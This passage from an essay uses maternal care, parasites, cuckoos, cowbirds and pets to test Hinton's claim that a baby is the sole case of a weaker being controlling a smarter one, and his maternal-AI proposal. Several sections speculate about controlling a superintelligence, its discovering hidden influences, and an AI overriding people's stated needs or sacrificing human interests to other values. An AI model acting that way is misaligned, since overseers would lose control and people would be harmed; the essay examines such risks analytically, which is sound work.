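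The circumstances in which mothers withdraw care are more consistent than the rates at which they do so. Mothers are more likely to withdraw care when they are short of food, when nobody will help them, or when the infant has little chance of surviving. *Murderous side of maternal instincts*, a review of Hrdy's book in Times Higher Education, says that raising a child to self-sufficiency takes up to 13 million calories. It also says that people in many societies without modern technology considered infanticide the best option when a child could not survive and trying to raise it might kill the mother.

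Other animals show the same pattern. Hrdy cites a long study of wild prairie dogs in which mothers abandoned about 10% of litters at birth. The mothers that did so tended to be underweight. Tamarins, small South American monkeys, rely on helpers to carry their young. In one captive colony, tamarin mothers had a 12% chance of abandoning their infants if they had older offspring to help, and a 57% chance if they didn't. In most other monkey and ape species, mothers manage with less help and very rarely abandon their young.

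In modern countries, a mother's youth, closely spaced births and a lack of support raise the risk that she will kill her baby at birth. Nautilus, an American science magazine, describes research by Ciani and Fontanesi, who found no mental illness among mothers who had killed their newborns. They explained the killings as a way of saving resources for children born in better conditions. The absence of illness fits the theory but does not prove it, since a frightened woman who has hidden her pregnancy may also act out of panic or shame. Hrdy told the magazine that these killings often happen before the mother has started nursing.

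A newborn therefore has the least influence over its mother in the first days, before she has become attached to it, and when she is poor and alone. It also needs her most at these times. A mother with enough food and help may respond to her baby almost every time, but that is weak evidence of what she would do without that support.

### Child homicide and the dispute over stepfathers

In *Evolutionary Social Psychology and Family Homicide* (1988), the Canadian psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson used killings to study conflict within families. They argued that homicide is a useful measure of conflict because reports of it are less biased than reports of lesser harm. They reasoned that if relatedness reduces conflict, people should kill close genetic relatives less often than others they live with. The risk that a parent will kill a child falls as the child grows older, which is consistent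 with evolutionary theory, since an older child has already survived the most dangerous years and would take more to replace.

Their best-known finding concerns stepfathers. In Canada from 1974 to 1990, genetic fathers beat children under five to death at a rate of 2.6 a year for every million children living with them. For stepfathers the rate was 321.6, more than 120 times as high. Counts alone would not show this difference, because few small children have stepfathers. Even at the higher rate, only about one in 3,100 small children living with a stepfather was beaten to death by him each year.

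Stepfathers may differ from genetic fathers in other ways that explain some of the gap. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Russell Jonsson (2019) repeated the analysis with British data in *Child homicides by stepfathers*. They found that young stepchildren faced about 16 times the risk that genetic children did, far below the hundredfold difference that Daly and Wilson had reported. They noted that stepfathers tend to be younger, and that official records often call a man a stepfather when he does not live with the child. After they allowed for the fathers' age and other factors, the risk from men who lived with the child was about six times as high for young stepchildren as for genetic children. Stepchildren over four were at no greater risk than genetic children.

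In *“Cinderella Effects” in Lethal Child Abuse Are Genuine and Large*, Daly (2022) welcomed the new data but accused the critics of factual errors and of ignoring other research. In *An assessment of some proposed exceptions to the phenomenon of nepotistic discrimination*, Daly and Wilson (2001) had already answered another objection, that the danger comes from mothers' boyfriends and not from married stepfathers. In Canadian data, they found that being a stepparent and being unmarried each raised the risk with the other held constant.

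Both sides agree that young stepchildren face a higher risk and disagree mainly about its size and causes. Even a sixfold difference does not prove that the missing genetic tie is responsible, because stepfathers may differ from genetic fathers in other ways that the homicide records do not show. Adoptive fathers also lack that tie, yet those in Abraham's brain study behaved much like genetic fathers. Unlike those men, who had chosen to raise a child, a stepfather may have wanted only a relationship with the child's mother.

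Time spent with a child may affect everyday care more than genetic relatedness does. Hrdy compares two groups of African foragers, the !Kung San and the Aka. In both, a man has about a 95% chance of being the genetic father of his partner's children. But !Kung fathers do relatively little infant care, while Aka fathers do a great deal and are within arm's reach of their infants about 47% of the time. Hrdy thinks this closeness makes them more responsive.

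### The other people who protect infants

According to Hrdy, mothers are sensitive to their circumstances because humans evolved to share the care of children. Unlike young apes, which feed themselves after weaning, children in foraging societies need food from adults for many years. Their mothers often have another baby long before the older ones can support themselves. A foraging mother could not meet all these needs alone, so Hrdy argues that fathers, grandmothers, older children and neighbours must have helped throughout much of human evolution.

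Among the Efé of Central Africa, group members pass a baby around from its first day. By 18 weeks it spends 60% of the daytime with people other than its mother, and on average 14 people look after it. Hadza children in Tanzania grow faster and are more likely to survive if a female relative past childbearing age helps gather food for them. Not all foragers share care this much. Among the !Kung, for example, mothers do most of it themselves.

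The Bari of Venezuela believe that a child can have more than one biological father, and a man the mother names as a second father helps provide for her child. Of 194 children with a second father, 80% survived to age 15, compared with 64% of 628 children without one. Extra food may account for much of the difference. But women tend to choose good hunters and fishermen as second fathers, and such men may also prefer healthier women, so the comparison does not show exactly how much a second father helps.

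Fathers are less dependable than these examples suggest. Hrdy cites a White House estimate that American parents failed to pay some $34 billion in child support each year, and notes that women head about a quarter of the world's households. When a father leaves, the child's safety depends more on relatives, neighbours and the state.

The law can protect an infant from its mother, but it can also make abandonment easier. A California law that took effect in 2001 lets a mother leave her newborn at a hospital emergency ward within 72 hours of birth without penalty. Hrdy agrees that this is better than leaving the baby in a rubbish bin, but she objects that the deadline falls before most mothers have started producing milk and become attached to their babies, so it may push a hesitant mother to give up her baby. She would give mothers weeks instead, and a safe place to stay with their babies.

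Hrdy's proposal suggests that other people protect infants in two ways. They can take over when a mother fails, as an aunt or a foster parent does, or they can help her so that she doesn't fail. In a later essay, Hrdy called shared care "vitally important for infant survival". If she is right, infants never relied on their mothers alone, and a mother's care depended partly on the help she received.

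Hinton's model leaves out most of this network. He mentions social pressure on mothers, which relatives and neighbours can apply because they are about as intelligent and powerful as the mother. They can see that a baby is hungry, argue with her, and take the baby away if they must. People could not do the same to a superintelligence, although other AIs might.

### Copying the care without the conflict

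Most mothers, however, do care for their children, even in terrible conditions. At La Maternité, 76% of the mothers did not leave their babies at the foundling home, although many were poor and the home was just across the street. Nisa, a !Kung woman whose life story Hrdy cites, lost all five of her children and said that she "almost died of the pain". She had not learned to withhold love, even though half the children in her community died before adulthood.

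A designer also has no reason to copy everything about mothers. Parent–offspring conflict arises because a mother and child share only half their genes and because the care she gives one child leaves less for others. An AI has no genes to pass on and would not need to save its strength for a future baby, and nobody would build one to favour sons. On this view, infanticide reflects limits that evolution placed on a mother's care, and engineers could build an AI without them.

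An AI's designers could leave out the genetic conflict, but care can also fall short when a carer values several things and cannot provide for them all. In the nursing example, the mother stopped because the month was worth 6 to one child and 8 to another, and she valued both children equally. Any carer that weighed these benefits equally would make the same choice. An AI that cared only about people might let one person go without to help others more. That could be fair, but that person would still lose out. If the AI also valued other things, such as scientific knowledge or the welfare of other AIs, it might sacrifice the interests of people in general. A designer would have to ensure that the AI valued people's welfare above everything else it valued, including things nobody intended it to value.

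The reply also makes mothers weaker evidence for Hinton's proposal. He cites them as proof that a stronger being can look after a weaker one, but their care depends on food, help and time with the baby. An AI whose care depended on none of these might be much safer than a mother. However, no mother has ever cared that way, so their success is only weak evidence that engineers could build such an AI.

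## Parasites and cuckoos that direct cleverer hosts

A fetus that raises its mother's blood sugar is her offspring, so her genes gain from some of what it takes, but some parasites influence animals that gain nothing from them. When a parasite changes its host's behaviour in ways that help the parasite spread or survive, biologists call this host manipulation. Many parasites have no brain, so these cases seem to contradict Hinton's uniqueness claim.

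Two Guardian readers objected to the claim soon after Hinton's radio interview in December 2024, in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence has a surprising blindspot* (Withers and Burt, 2025). George Burt's counterexamples were slavery and political oppression, and Rachel Withers's was coronaviruses, which she gave as one of many non-human things that regulate what people do.

Coronaviruses are a weak example of parasites directing their hosts. They changed human behaviour enormously in 2020, but mostly because people stayed apart to avoid infection, which made it harder for the virus to spread. A hurricane also keeps people indoors without controlling them. Rabies is a better example, since the virus can make an animal aggressive and is present in its saliva, so a bite passes it on. But much of the research on manipulation in mammals concerns a single-celled parasite.

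### Toxoplasma in rats

*Toxoplasma gondii* can infect any warm-blooded animal but reproduces sexually only in cats. In a rat, it forms brain cysts that may last for the rest of the rat's life. If a cat eats the rat, the parasite can complete its life cycle. Natural selection should therefore favour parasites that make rats easier for cats to catch.

Rats' fear of cats makes it harder for *Toxoplasma gondii* to get from a rat into a cat. Laboratory rats still avoid cat urine after hundreds of generations without meeting a cat. Berdoy, Webster and Macdonald (2000), in *Fatal attraction in rats infected with Toxoplasma gondii*, tested whether infection weakens this fear. Webster (2025) describes the method in *Who makes the decisions?*. The researchers put rats in outdoor pens two metres square, with a nest box in each corner. One box smelled of the rat's own urine, one of cat urine and one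 of rabbit urine, and the fourth held fresh wood chips and water. They included rabbit urine to check whether the rats were reacting to cats or to any unfamiliar mammal. They moved the smells around between tests, filmed the rats for 10 hours a night, and scored about 670 hours of video without knowing which rats were infected.

Uninfected rats strongly avoided the corner that smelled of cat. Infected rats did not, and Webster reports that they were significantly attracted to it. In the original paper, Berdoy and colleagues wrote more cautiously that infection turned aversion into attraction "in some cases". Infected and uninfected rats did not differ in their response to the rabbit smell. The experiment measured only where the rats spent their time. Webster considers it unethical to let cats hunt the rats, so the researchers had to infer that the attraction would be fatal.

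Several findings count against another explanation, that infected rats behave strangely just because they are ill. Infected rats were more active than uninfected ones, whereas a sick rat would probably rest in its burrow. *Parasite-altered behaviour*, an earlier study by Berdoy, Webster and Macdonald of 36 rats living together in an outdoor enclosure, found that infection did not affect a rat's social rank or mating success, although infected rats explored new things more. Wild rats also carried parasites that spread directly from rat to rat and would die if a cat ate their host, and these parasites had no such effects on behaviour. *Predator Cat Odors Activate Sexual Arousal Pathways* (House, Vyas and Sapolsky, 2011) found that infection changed how brain regions needed for defensive behaviour responded to the smell of cats.

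The evidence from mice is less clear. *Neuroinflammation-Associated Aspecific Manipulation of Mouse Predator Fear by Toxoplasma gondii* reports that infected mice approached bobcat urine when it was the only smell available. When fox and guinea pig smells were also available, infected mice spent more time than uninfected mice exploring both and showed no special attraction to the bobcat smell. The study links the change to brain inflammation, which suggests a general loss of caution. The result may not apply to rats, because infection makes mice visibly ill but usually leaves rats healthy.

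Researchers also disagree about how the parasite changes behaviour. Webster and her collaborators found that infected cells released 350% more dopamine than uninfected ones, and the parasite has genes for an enzyme that makes dopamine's precursor. But when another laboratory deleted one of these genes or made it more active, dopamine levels in infected mice did not change. Webster now thinks several mechanisms, including hormones and the immune response, probably work together.

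The dispute matters to Hinton's claim because something can change an animal's behaviour without controlling it, just as a blow to the head can make a rat reckless. Toxoplasma looks more like a controller because the change it causes is selective and serves the parasite. The experiments on rats support both points fairly well. If the mouse study describes the usual case, the parasite may still benefit, because a cat can easily catch an incautious mouse, but it would be harder to tell manipulation from a side effect of disease that happens to help the parasite.

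### Infected wolves and people

Evidence from wild animals is mostly correlational. In *Parasitic infection increases risk-taking in a social, intermediate host carnivore*, Meyer, Cassidy and colleagues (2022) used 26 years of records from Yellowstone National Park, including blood tests from 229 wolves. Wolves whose territories overlapped more with areas of high cougar density were more likely to be infected. Compared with uninfected wolves, infected wolves had about 11 times the odds of leaving their pack and 46 times the odds of becoming a pack leader. The researchers estimated that half of infected males would leave their pack within six months of monitoring, compared with 21 months for half of uninfected males.

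These figures are very imprecise. The confidence interval for leaving a pack runs from about 1.3 times the odds to about 100 times, and the interval for leadership just includes no effect. The researchers also watched the two groups at different ages. They recorded an uninfected wolf's behaviour from the age of six months until its blood test, but an infected wolf's from its test onwards. Older wolves have had more opportunity to leave or lead a pack, and the models for these two behaviours adjusted for how long each wolf was watched but not for its age, so some of the difference may be due to age. *Toxoplasma gondii in Wild Cervids and Wild Canids*, a review, also lists age, habitat and contact with cougars as possible explanations for the association.

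It is also unclear what the parasite would gain. Meyer and colleagues suggest that infected leaders might take their packs closer to cougars, but they did not show this, and they found no link between infection and how a wolf died. Infection might even benefit a wolf, since pack leaders are the most likely to breed. Hyenas are a better candidate for manipulation. In a study Meyer's team cites, infected hyenas were more likely to be killed by lions, which are cats.

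Webster cites a study of Californian sea otters in which those with brain inflammation from Toxoplasma were 3.7 times as likely as uninfected otters to be attacked by sharks. The parasite cannot reproduce in a shark, so this added risk is a side effect of infection that does not benefit it. In some wild animals, behaviour may lead to infection rather than result from it. *Fallow deer approaching humans are more likely to be seropositive* reports that deer that approach people are more often infected, but bold deer may encounter the parasite more often, for example where people keep cats.

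Claims that Toxoplasma changes human behaviour have been widely publicised, and some studies support them. A review of 38 studies found that infected people had 2.7 times the odds of schizophrenia as uninfected people. But many of these studies drew on patients or other unrepresentative groups. In *Is Toxoplasma Gondii Infection Related to Brain and Behavior Impairments in Humans?*, Sugden, Moffitt and colleagues (2016) instead tested people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, within a year of one another, whom researchers had followed since childhood. Of the 837 people tested at age 38, 236 (28%) had antibodies to the parasite.

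Sugden and colleagues compared infected and uninfected people on 27 measures, including mental illness, criminal convictions, accidents, personality and intelligence. The only statistically significant difference was that infected people scored slightly worse on a memory test, and chance would produce about one such result in 27 comparisons. Suicide attempts were more common among infected people (3.4% against 1.3%), but there were only 16 cases and the difference fell just short of significance. The study could have missed a real effect on schizophrenia, because only 24 of those tested had it. It also couldn't show whether people's behaviour had changed after they were infected.

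*Fatal Attraction Phenomenon in Humans* reports that, compared with uninfected people of the same sex, infected men found the smell of cat urine more attractive and infected women found it less attractive. A parasite that steered people towards cats should not have opposite effects on men and women. Cats also rarely eat people now, so any such effect is probably left over from the parasite's evolution in other animals. The rat is therefore a better counterexample to Hinton's claim.

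### How a cuckoo chick gets a whole brood's food

Toxoplasma alters its host's brain from inside, but a cuckoo chick can influence its hosts only through its appearance and voice, as a baby does. The common cuckoo is a brood parasite, which leaves its young for another species to raise. In *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*, the Cambridge zoologist Davies (1999) describes how the female removes one egg from a nest and lays her own in its place in less than ten seconds. Her chick usually hatches first. Within hours, while still naked and blind, it pushes the other eggs out of the nest. The hosts then feed it for about five weeks, by which time it may weigh six times as much as they do.

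A cuckoo chick needs as much food as a whole brood of reed warblers, one of its usual hosts, but has only one mouth to show them. Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998), in *Nestling cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, exploit hosts with begging calls*, tested whether the chick's size was enough to make the warblers bring that much. They put single blackbird or song thrush chicks, which are also large, in reed warbler nests, and the warblers did not bring them enough food. When the researchers played a recording of a cuckoo's begging call beside a blackbird chick, the warblers brought enough for a brood, as Times Higher Education reported.

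The call works because it sounds like many hungry chicks. Reed warblers judge how much food to bring from the open mouths they see and the calls they hear. Kilner, Noble and Davies (1999) showed in *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication* that a single cuckoo, which displays less open mouth than a brood would, makes up the difference by calling unusually fast.

Warbler chicks exaggerate less, partly because, like a human infant at weaning, they share genes with the siblings who would get less food. A cuckoo chick is unrelated to the hosts' young, so it loses nothing genetically if they starve. It benefits from begging as long as the extra food outweighs the energy it spends and the risk of attracting a predator.

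Begging must still suit the host. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* describes the Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo of Australia, whose newly hatched chicks call like the young of its usual host, the superb fairy-wren. When researchers moved cuckoo chicks to the nests of buff-rumped thornbills, the chicks' calls changed over the following days until they closely resembled those of thornbill chicks. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* reports that a cuckoo's exaggerated calls reduced care in a species that cuckoos seldom use as hosts.

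### Why hosts do not simply escape

Hosts do evolve defences, and brood parasites evolve ways around them, in what biologists call an arms race. Many hosts of the common cuckoo throw out eggs that don't look like their own, and the cuckoos that use those hosts lay matching eggs. Birds whose nests are unsuitable for cuckoos rarely reject odd eggs, which suggests that cuckoos caused the defence to evolve. *Dynamics of evolutionary succession and coordination between opposite adaptations in cuckoo hosts* compared magpie-robins with shamas, which the researchers believed were under less pressure from cuckoos. Magpie-robins rejected about half the odd-looking model eggs, and shamas rejected 13% to 23%.

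Once a cuckoo's egg looks like the host's own, however, rejecting it becomes risky. Davies and his colleagues calculated the risk for reed warblers, which normally lay four eggs. A pair that accepts every egg raises young from all four if there is no cuckoo egg, and from none if there is. A pair that tries to reject cuckoo eggs picks the wrong egg 30% of the time. If it picks the right one, it keeps an average of 2.5 of its own eggs, because the cuckoo has already taken one and the warblers sometimes crack another. Its average with a cuckoo egg in the nest is 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75. If there is no cuckoo egg, its mistakes leave it with an average of 3.6 eggs instead of 4.

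If *p* is the proportion of nests with a cuckoo egg, rejection pays when

*3.6(1 − p) + 1.75p > 4(1 − p)*

which is when *p* is above about 19%. Across Britain, cuckoos lay in only about 6% of reed warbler nests, so most pairs do better to accept an egg that looks right. The warblers' behaviour roughly fits this. They accepted 97% of well-matched model eggs, but when the researchers placed a stuffed cuckoo on the nest, they rejected 56%. At Wicken Fen, near Cambridge, the proportion of nests with cuckoo eggs fell from 22% in 1985 to between 2% and 6% in the mid-1990s. Over the same period, the warblers' rejection of odd-looking model eggs fell from 75% to 25%, too fast for genetic change to explain.

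Unequal stakes also help the cuckoo, by making selection for better deception stronger than selection for better detection. The biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued in 1979 that a rabbit tends to outrun a fox because the rabbit would lose its life and the fox only its dinner. Similarly, a cuckoo whose egg fails to fool its hosts loses that offspring, while a warbler that is fooled loses one brood and may be able to breed again. Selection on the cuckoo is also stronger because every cuckoo descends from birds that fooled their hosts, whereas many warblers descend from birds that never met a cuckoo.

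Davies noted that even hosts that reject odd eggs go on to feed a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like their own. This may be because learning to recognise chicks is risky. If a pair had a cuckoo in the nest with its first brood, it might learn to treat the cuckoo as its own chick and reject its real young in later years.

Some hosts have nevertheless begun to detect the chick. In 2003 Naomi Langmore, Sarah Hunt and Rebecca Kilner reported in *Nature* that superb fairy-wrens sometimes abandon a cuckoo chick and leave it to starve. According to Taylor's *Cuckoo calls?* (2003), a message to an Australian birdwatchers' mailing list, they suggested that the bronze-cuckoo's begging call had evolved to resemble the fairy-wren's. A chick therefore needs a convincing call to keep this host's care.

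Cuckoos are a problem for Hinton's proposal as well as his uniqueness claim. They exploit the same responses that make the warblers good parents, so false signs of need can fool a carer that responds to real ones. Some writers call pets social parasites for a similar reason. An AI that cared about people and judged their needs by their distress might give too much to those who exaggerated, or to software that imitated a person in trouble.

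The AI could check whether the need was real, but checking has drawbacks. By Davies's figures, a reed warbler that looks for cuckoo eggs loses a tenth of its own eggs even if no cuckoo comes. A suspicious AI would sometimes refuse help to someone who needed it. It would also have to trust its own view of what people need over what they tell it, which would leave them with less control. A much more intelligent carer should make fewer mistakes than a warbler, but it might also face much better imitations.

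### Cowbirds that destroy nests

Some brood parasites may also punish hosts that resist. The brown-headed cowbird of North America lays eggs that look very different from those of many of its hosts, yet most of these hosts accept them. One of them is the prothonotary warbler, a small songbird that nests in holes and can raise some of its own young alongside a cowbird. In *Retaliatory mafia behavior by a parasitic cowbird favors host acceptance*, Hoover and Robinson (2007) tested what would happen if the warblers rejected the eggs. They used 182 nests in boxes on greased poles to keep out predators other than cowbirds. Since these warblers do not remove cowbird eggs, the researchers removed the eggs themselves.

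| What the researchers did | Nests | Nests later attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Removed the cowbird egg and let cowbirds return | 46 | 56% |
| Left the cowbird egg | 32 | 6% |
| Let cowbirds in, but none had laid there | 72 | 20% |
| Removed the cowbird egg, then kept cowbirds out | 16 | 0% |
| Kept cowbirds out from the start | 16 | 0% |

The researchers identified the cowbirds as the attackers by comparing the groups, without seeing them attack. The comparison is persuasive because removing the egg led to attacks only where cowbirds could get back in. Where cowbirds could still enter, nests with the egg removed produced 60% fewer young warblers than nests where it stayed. Warblers that lost their eggs usually built again, and cowbirds laid in 85% of the new nests, compared with 36% of other nests at the time. The attacks on nests without a cowbird egg may also have been a way to make warblers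 start again, which Hoover and Robinson call "farming".

Destroying the nest does not bring back the cowbird's egg, so it is less obvious why selection would favour it. *Plastic behaviors in hosts promote the emergence of retaliatory parasites* offers an answer from a mathematical model, in which hosts that can adjust their behaviour after an attack become more likely to accept the next egg, and the parasite's later young benefit. *Coevolutionary interactions between farmers and mafia induce host acceptance* notes that, in several such models, hosts do best to accept the egg when retaliation is likely. Hoover and Robinson did not test whether individual warblers learn to accept eggs after an attack, because the warblers had not removed the eggs themselves.

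Retaliation could let a parasite control even a host that recognises the foreign egg and would otherwise remove it. But the cowbird is not an example of a weak being controlling a stronger one. It weighs 35–42 grams, compared with the warbler's 14–16, and nothing suggests that it is less intelligent. Its control depends on being able to do damage that the warbler cannot prevent. People could threaten a superintelligence in this way only while they could still harm it.

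### Whether these cases refute Hinton

If control means changing what a more intelligent animal does, for one's own benefit and against that animal's interests, then Hinton's uniqueness claim is false. Toxoplasma fits his December 2025 wording, which uses "much" twice, better than the baby does, because a single cell has no intelligence, while a rat can learn, explore and compete for rank. If a baby controls its mother by crying, then a cuckoo chick also controls its hosts, since it gets food from adults of another species in much the same way.

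Hinton could object that Toxoplasma has no aims and is only the instrument through which evolution controls the rat. The same objection would apply to the baby, since a newborn has no plan when it cries and Hinton credits evolution with giving it control over its mother. He might instead require that a controller be able to get different things at different times. Toxoplasma would fail this test because it could not steer the rat away from cats if that became useful. A cuckoo chick would also fail because it gets little except food and warmth. The baby does only slightly better, because its mother decides what its cry means.

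Hinton's best reply is to return to his 2024 wording and say that parasites are not *good* examples, since they harm their hosts. But he would then be conceding that the baby is not the only case of a being directing a cleverer one.

Parasites are a poor model for people mainly because their hosts cannot find or remove the cause of their behaviour. A rat does not know that it has cysts in its brain. Webster's team, which did know about the cysts, gave infected rats either drugs that kill the parasite or haloperidol, an antipsychotic. Both kinds of drug helped prevent the attraction to cats, and haloperidol worked at least as well as the antiparasitic drugs. A superintelligence would be more like the researchers than the rat, because it could study its own workings and might well discover a hidden influence that people had put there. People would have to deceive it indefinitely, which is harder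 than outwitting it once, and Hinton thinks they could not do even that.

Having more at stake would not help people the way it helps cuckoos. High stakes make cuckoos better at deception only because those that fail leave fewer descendants. Cuckoos have had countless attempts, against hosts that change no faster than they do. People might not get a second attempt if they lost control of a superintelligence, which could change within days.

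A cuckoo chick and a human baby both depend on an adult that responds to begging, but the cuckoo also depends on deceiving that adult. A reed warbler that understood what was in its nest would have every reason to stop feeding it, whereas a mother would still want her baby to live even if she understood exactly why its cry moved her.

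## Cats, dogs and livestock under human care

Unlike a reed warbler feeding a cuckoo, cat owners know what species they are feeding. One reply to Hinton is that housecats have already managed what he wants for people. On this view, cats have "aligned" a far more intelligent species, which in AI safety means getting it to act as they would want, largely by appealing to feelings that evolved for human babies.

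People have kept animals for more than 10,000 years and now keep tens of billions of them, so this is the largest record of less intelligent beings living under much more intelligent ones. It includes cats that sleep on their owners' beds, as well as pigs and chickens raised for food.

### The cry inside a cat's purr

Karen McComb, who studies animal communication, became interested in purring because her cat kept waking her in the morning with a purr she found hard to ignore, according to the University of Sussex's *Research reveals how cats purrfect the art of exploitation*. For *The cry embedded within the purr* (2009), McComb, Taylor and colleagues had owners record ten cats at home, because the cats tended to fall silent or leave when strangers came. Some purrs came from cats seeking food and others from cats that were not. The researchers played both kinds at the same volume to 50 people,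 who judged the food-seeking purrs more urgent and less pleasant. Even people who had never owned a cat heard the difference, though it was larger among cat owners, as the biology blog Why Evolution Is True notes in *A cat's "solicitation purr" contains a cry* (2015).

The food-seeking purrs contained a higher sound, rather like a meow, at an average of 380 hertz, which is similar to the frequency of a human baby's cry. When the researchers removed only this sound, listeners found the purr less urgent, though no more pleasant. McComb's team suggested that cats exploit a sensitivity that mammals have to the cries of their young.

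The experiment measured how people rated recordings and did not test whether they would then feed a cat. Not all cats purr this way. McComb thinks the habit develops mostly in cats that live one-to-one with an owner, since a purr might go unnoticed in a busy household. This suggests that cats learn it. Tony Buffington, a professor of veterinary medicine, told Scientific American's *Manipulative meow* that animals so dependent on people watch how they respond to any signal and repeat whatever works. Evolution may have helped too. A 2025 study by Russo, Schild and Knörnschild found that meows vary more in domestic cats than in wild ones, and the German science news service idw reports that domestication has probably made cats' calls more flexible.

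People can't tell much from a meow, however. In *Classification of domestic cat (Felis catus) vocalizations* (2003), people listened to meows that 12 cats had made in five situations and tried to identify the situation. They did only modestly better than chance, although experience with cats helped. So a cat, like a baby, can summon a person more easily than it can tell that person what it wants. Its influence also ends when its owner disagrees about what should happen. Owners take cats to the vet, sometimes to be neutered, even when the cats yowl all the way there. Cats can get people to feed them and open doors, but AI researchers mean much more than that by alignment.

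### The dog's gaze and eyebrows

In 2015 Miho Nagasawa and her colleagues reported in *Science* that dogs and their owners raise each other's oxytocin by looking into each other's eyes. They measured the hormone in urine before and after dog and owner spent half an hour together. It rose in dogs that gazed at their owners for a long time and in those dogs' owners, but not in hand-reared wolves or their owners. Nagasawa's team concluded that dogs had evolved the ability to trigger the hormonal loop that bonds a human mother to her infant.

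Kekecs, Szollosi and colleagues (2016) re-analysed the data in a commentary with the same title as the original paper, *Oxytocin-gaze positive loop and the coevolution of human–dog bonds*. They found that oxytocin had risen in women, whether they owned dogs or wolves, and had stayed level or fallen slightly in men. Women made up 82% of the dog owners but only 55% of the wolf owners, which could explain why the dogs seemed to have more effect. The study also included only 11 wolves. Even if a wolf's gaze affected its owner as much as a dog's did, a test with so few wolves would fail to detect the effect 71% of the time.

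Later experiments gave the idea little support. Marshall-Pescini, Schaebs and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Oxytocin in the Dog–Owner Relationship*, asked 20 women to spend 15 minutes stroking and talking to their own dog, a dog they knew slightly, or a furry toy. They found no overall rise in oxytocin in the women or the dogs, and it made no difference which of the three the women stroked. *Canine Endogenous Oxytocin Responses to Dog-Walking and Affiliative Human–Dog Interactions* also reports no substantial change in oxytocin in 26 dogs.

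Wirobski, Range and colleagues (2021), in *Life experience rather than domestication accounts for dogs’ increased oxytocin release*, compared 10 wolves with 11 dogs, all raised by hand and kept in packs in the same way. Neither the wolves nor the pack dogs had more oxytocin after more petting, and the women who petted them showed no change. In 10 pet dogs, though, oxytocin was higher after more contact with their owners. The researchers therefore attribute the hormonal response to life as a pet rather than to domestication. All these results depend on a difficult measurement, and *Advances in human oxytocin measurement*, a review, describes unsolved problems with the methods.

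Owners may draw on parental feeling when they look after a dog, whatever role oxytocin plays. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues cite a brain-scanning study in which mothers looked at pictures of their own child and their own dog. Both kinds of picture activated a common network of regions involved in emotion, reward and social understanding.

A dog's face may also help it get care. Kaminski, Waller and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution of facial muscle anatomy in dogs*, dissected the heads of six dogs and four wolves. The dogs had a muscle that raises the inner eyebrow, while the wolves had at most a few fibres and a tendon in its place. The researchers also filmed 27 shelter dogs and nine wolves for about two minutes each as a stranger stood in front of them. The typical dog raised its inner eyebrows ten times and the typical wolf twice, and only dogs made the strongest movements. The movement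 makes the eyes look bigger and more like an infant's. An earlier study found that shelter dogs found homes sooner if they made this movement more often. Kaminski and colleagues proposed that people had preferred such dogs for thousands of years, mostly without realising it, and that this preference caused the muscle to evolve.

Later studies of the dog's wild relatives cast doubt on that history. Cunningham, Shankar and colleagues found a well-developed version of the muscle in coyotes (*Coyotes can do 'puppy dog eyes' too*, 2024), and Sexton, Diogo and colleagues also concluded that such muscles are not unique to dogs (*Raising an Eye at Facial Muscle Morphology in Canids*, 2024). De Souza-Junior, Souza and colleagues then found the muscle in all 12 animals they dissected from four wild South American species, whose ancestors split from those of wolves and dogs 9 to 10 million years ago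 (*Beyond Domestication*, 2026). The simplest explanation is that the muscle is ancient and that grey wolves largely lost it. The eyebrow raise that the muscle produces may not even be a signal, since de Souza-Junior and colleagues cite a study in which 94% of these raises coincided with movements of the dog's eyes.

Domestication may still have changed how dogs use the muscle, because their facial muscles contain more fast-acting fibres than those of wolves. If people at a shelter choose the dog with the sad eyes, its face helps it, whether or not earlier generations of people helped shape that face.

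### Whether pets exploit their owners

Hamilton's rule does not easily explain why people feed animals of other species, since an owner and a pet are effectively unrelated. In *Why do people love their pets?* (1997), the British psychologist John Archer argued that pets exploit responses that evolved for relationships between people, above all between parents and children. Infant-like features attract the owner at first, and the attachment lasts because the owner credits the animal with human thoughts and feelings. Archer suggested that, in evolutionary terms, pets may be social parasites like cuckoos.

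The usual reply is that owners benefit too. Dogs herd, hunt and guard, cats kill mice in grain stores, and both provide company. An animal that gives its owner as much as it takes is a partner rather than a parasite. Archer considered these benefits but doubted that they made up for the resources owners spend on their animals. He may be right about a lapdog in a city flat but wrong about a sheepdog.

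But whether a pet helps its owner have more surviving children matters far more to evolutionary biologists than to an owner who wants a cat's company and gets it. Owners could also accept everything in Archer's article and still care for their cats, just as a mother can learn where her care comes from and still care for her child.

Pets therefore undermine Hinton's uniqueness claim but support his model claim. If summoning help counts as control, a cat has about as much control as a baby. But some people look after a cat devotedly for 15 years, even though it belongs to another species and will never be their equal. Evidently, a carer doesn't need to expect the weaker party to grow up.

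### People reshape the animals they care for

If Kaminski's team was right about the eyebrows, dogs would have gained some influence over people, but only by becoming the kind of dog people liked. People would have decided, knowingly or not, which dogs had puppies.

Breeders have made such changes quickly. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia, choosing only the tamest in each generation. His first foxes were not fully wild, because they came from fur farms where people had already been breeding foxes for generations. Within a few decades, many of their descendants wagged their tails and whined for human attention.

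Dogs may have become more deferential in the same way. In Wirobski and colleagues' experiment, pack dogs and pet dogs licked their lips, yawned or shook themselves about 1.4 times a minute while a person petted them, compared with 0.5 times for wolves. These can be signs of stress, but lip-licking is also how a lower-ranking dog or wolf greets a higher-ranking one. The researchers saw tentative support for the idea that people selected dogs for submissiveness, which would make them easier to work with.

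Some of the changes that people like are bad for the dog. Pugs and French bulldogs have baby-like faces, and many of them struggle to breathe because breeders have shortened their skulls. Katy Evans and Vicki Adams reported in 2010 that in Britain, more than 80% of French bulldog, bulldog and Boston terrier litters were born by caesarean section. Owners of these breeds are often devoted to their dogs and pay large vet's bills. The harm comes from breeders supplying a face that buyers find lovable, not from cruelty or neglect.

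Farmers have changed animals even more, with less affection. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised a 1957 strain of meat chicken and a 2005 strain on the same feed. At eight weeks, the 1957 birds weighed about 0.9 kilograms and the 2005 birds 4.2. Birds that grow this fast are prone to lameness and heart failure.

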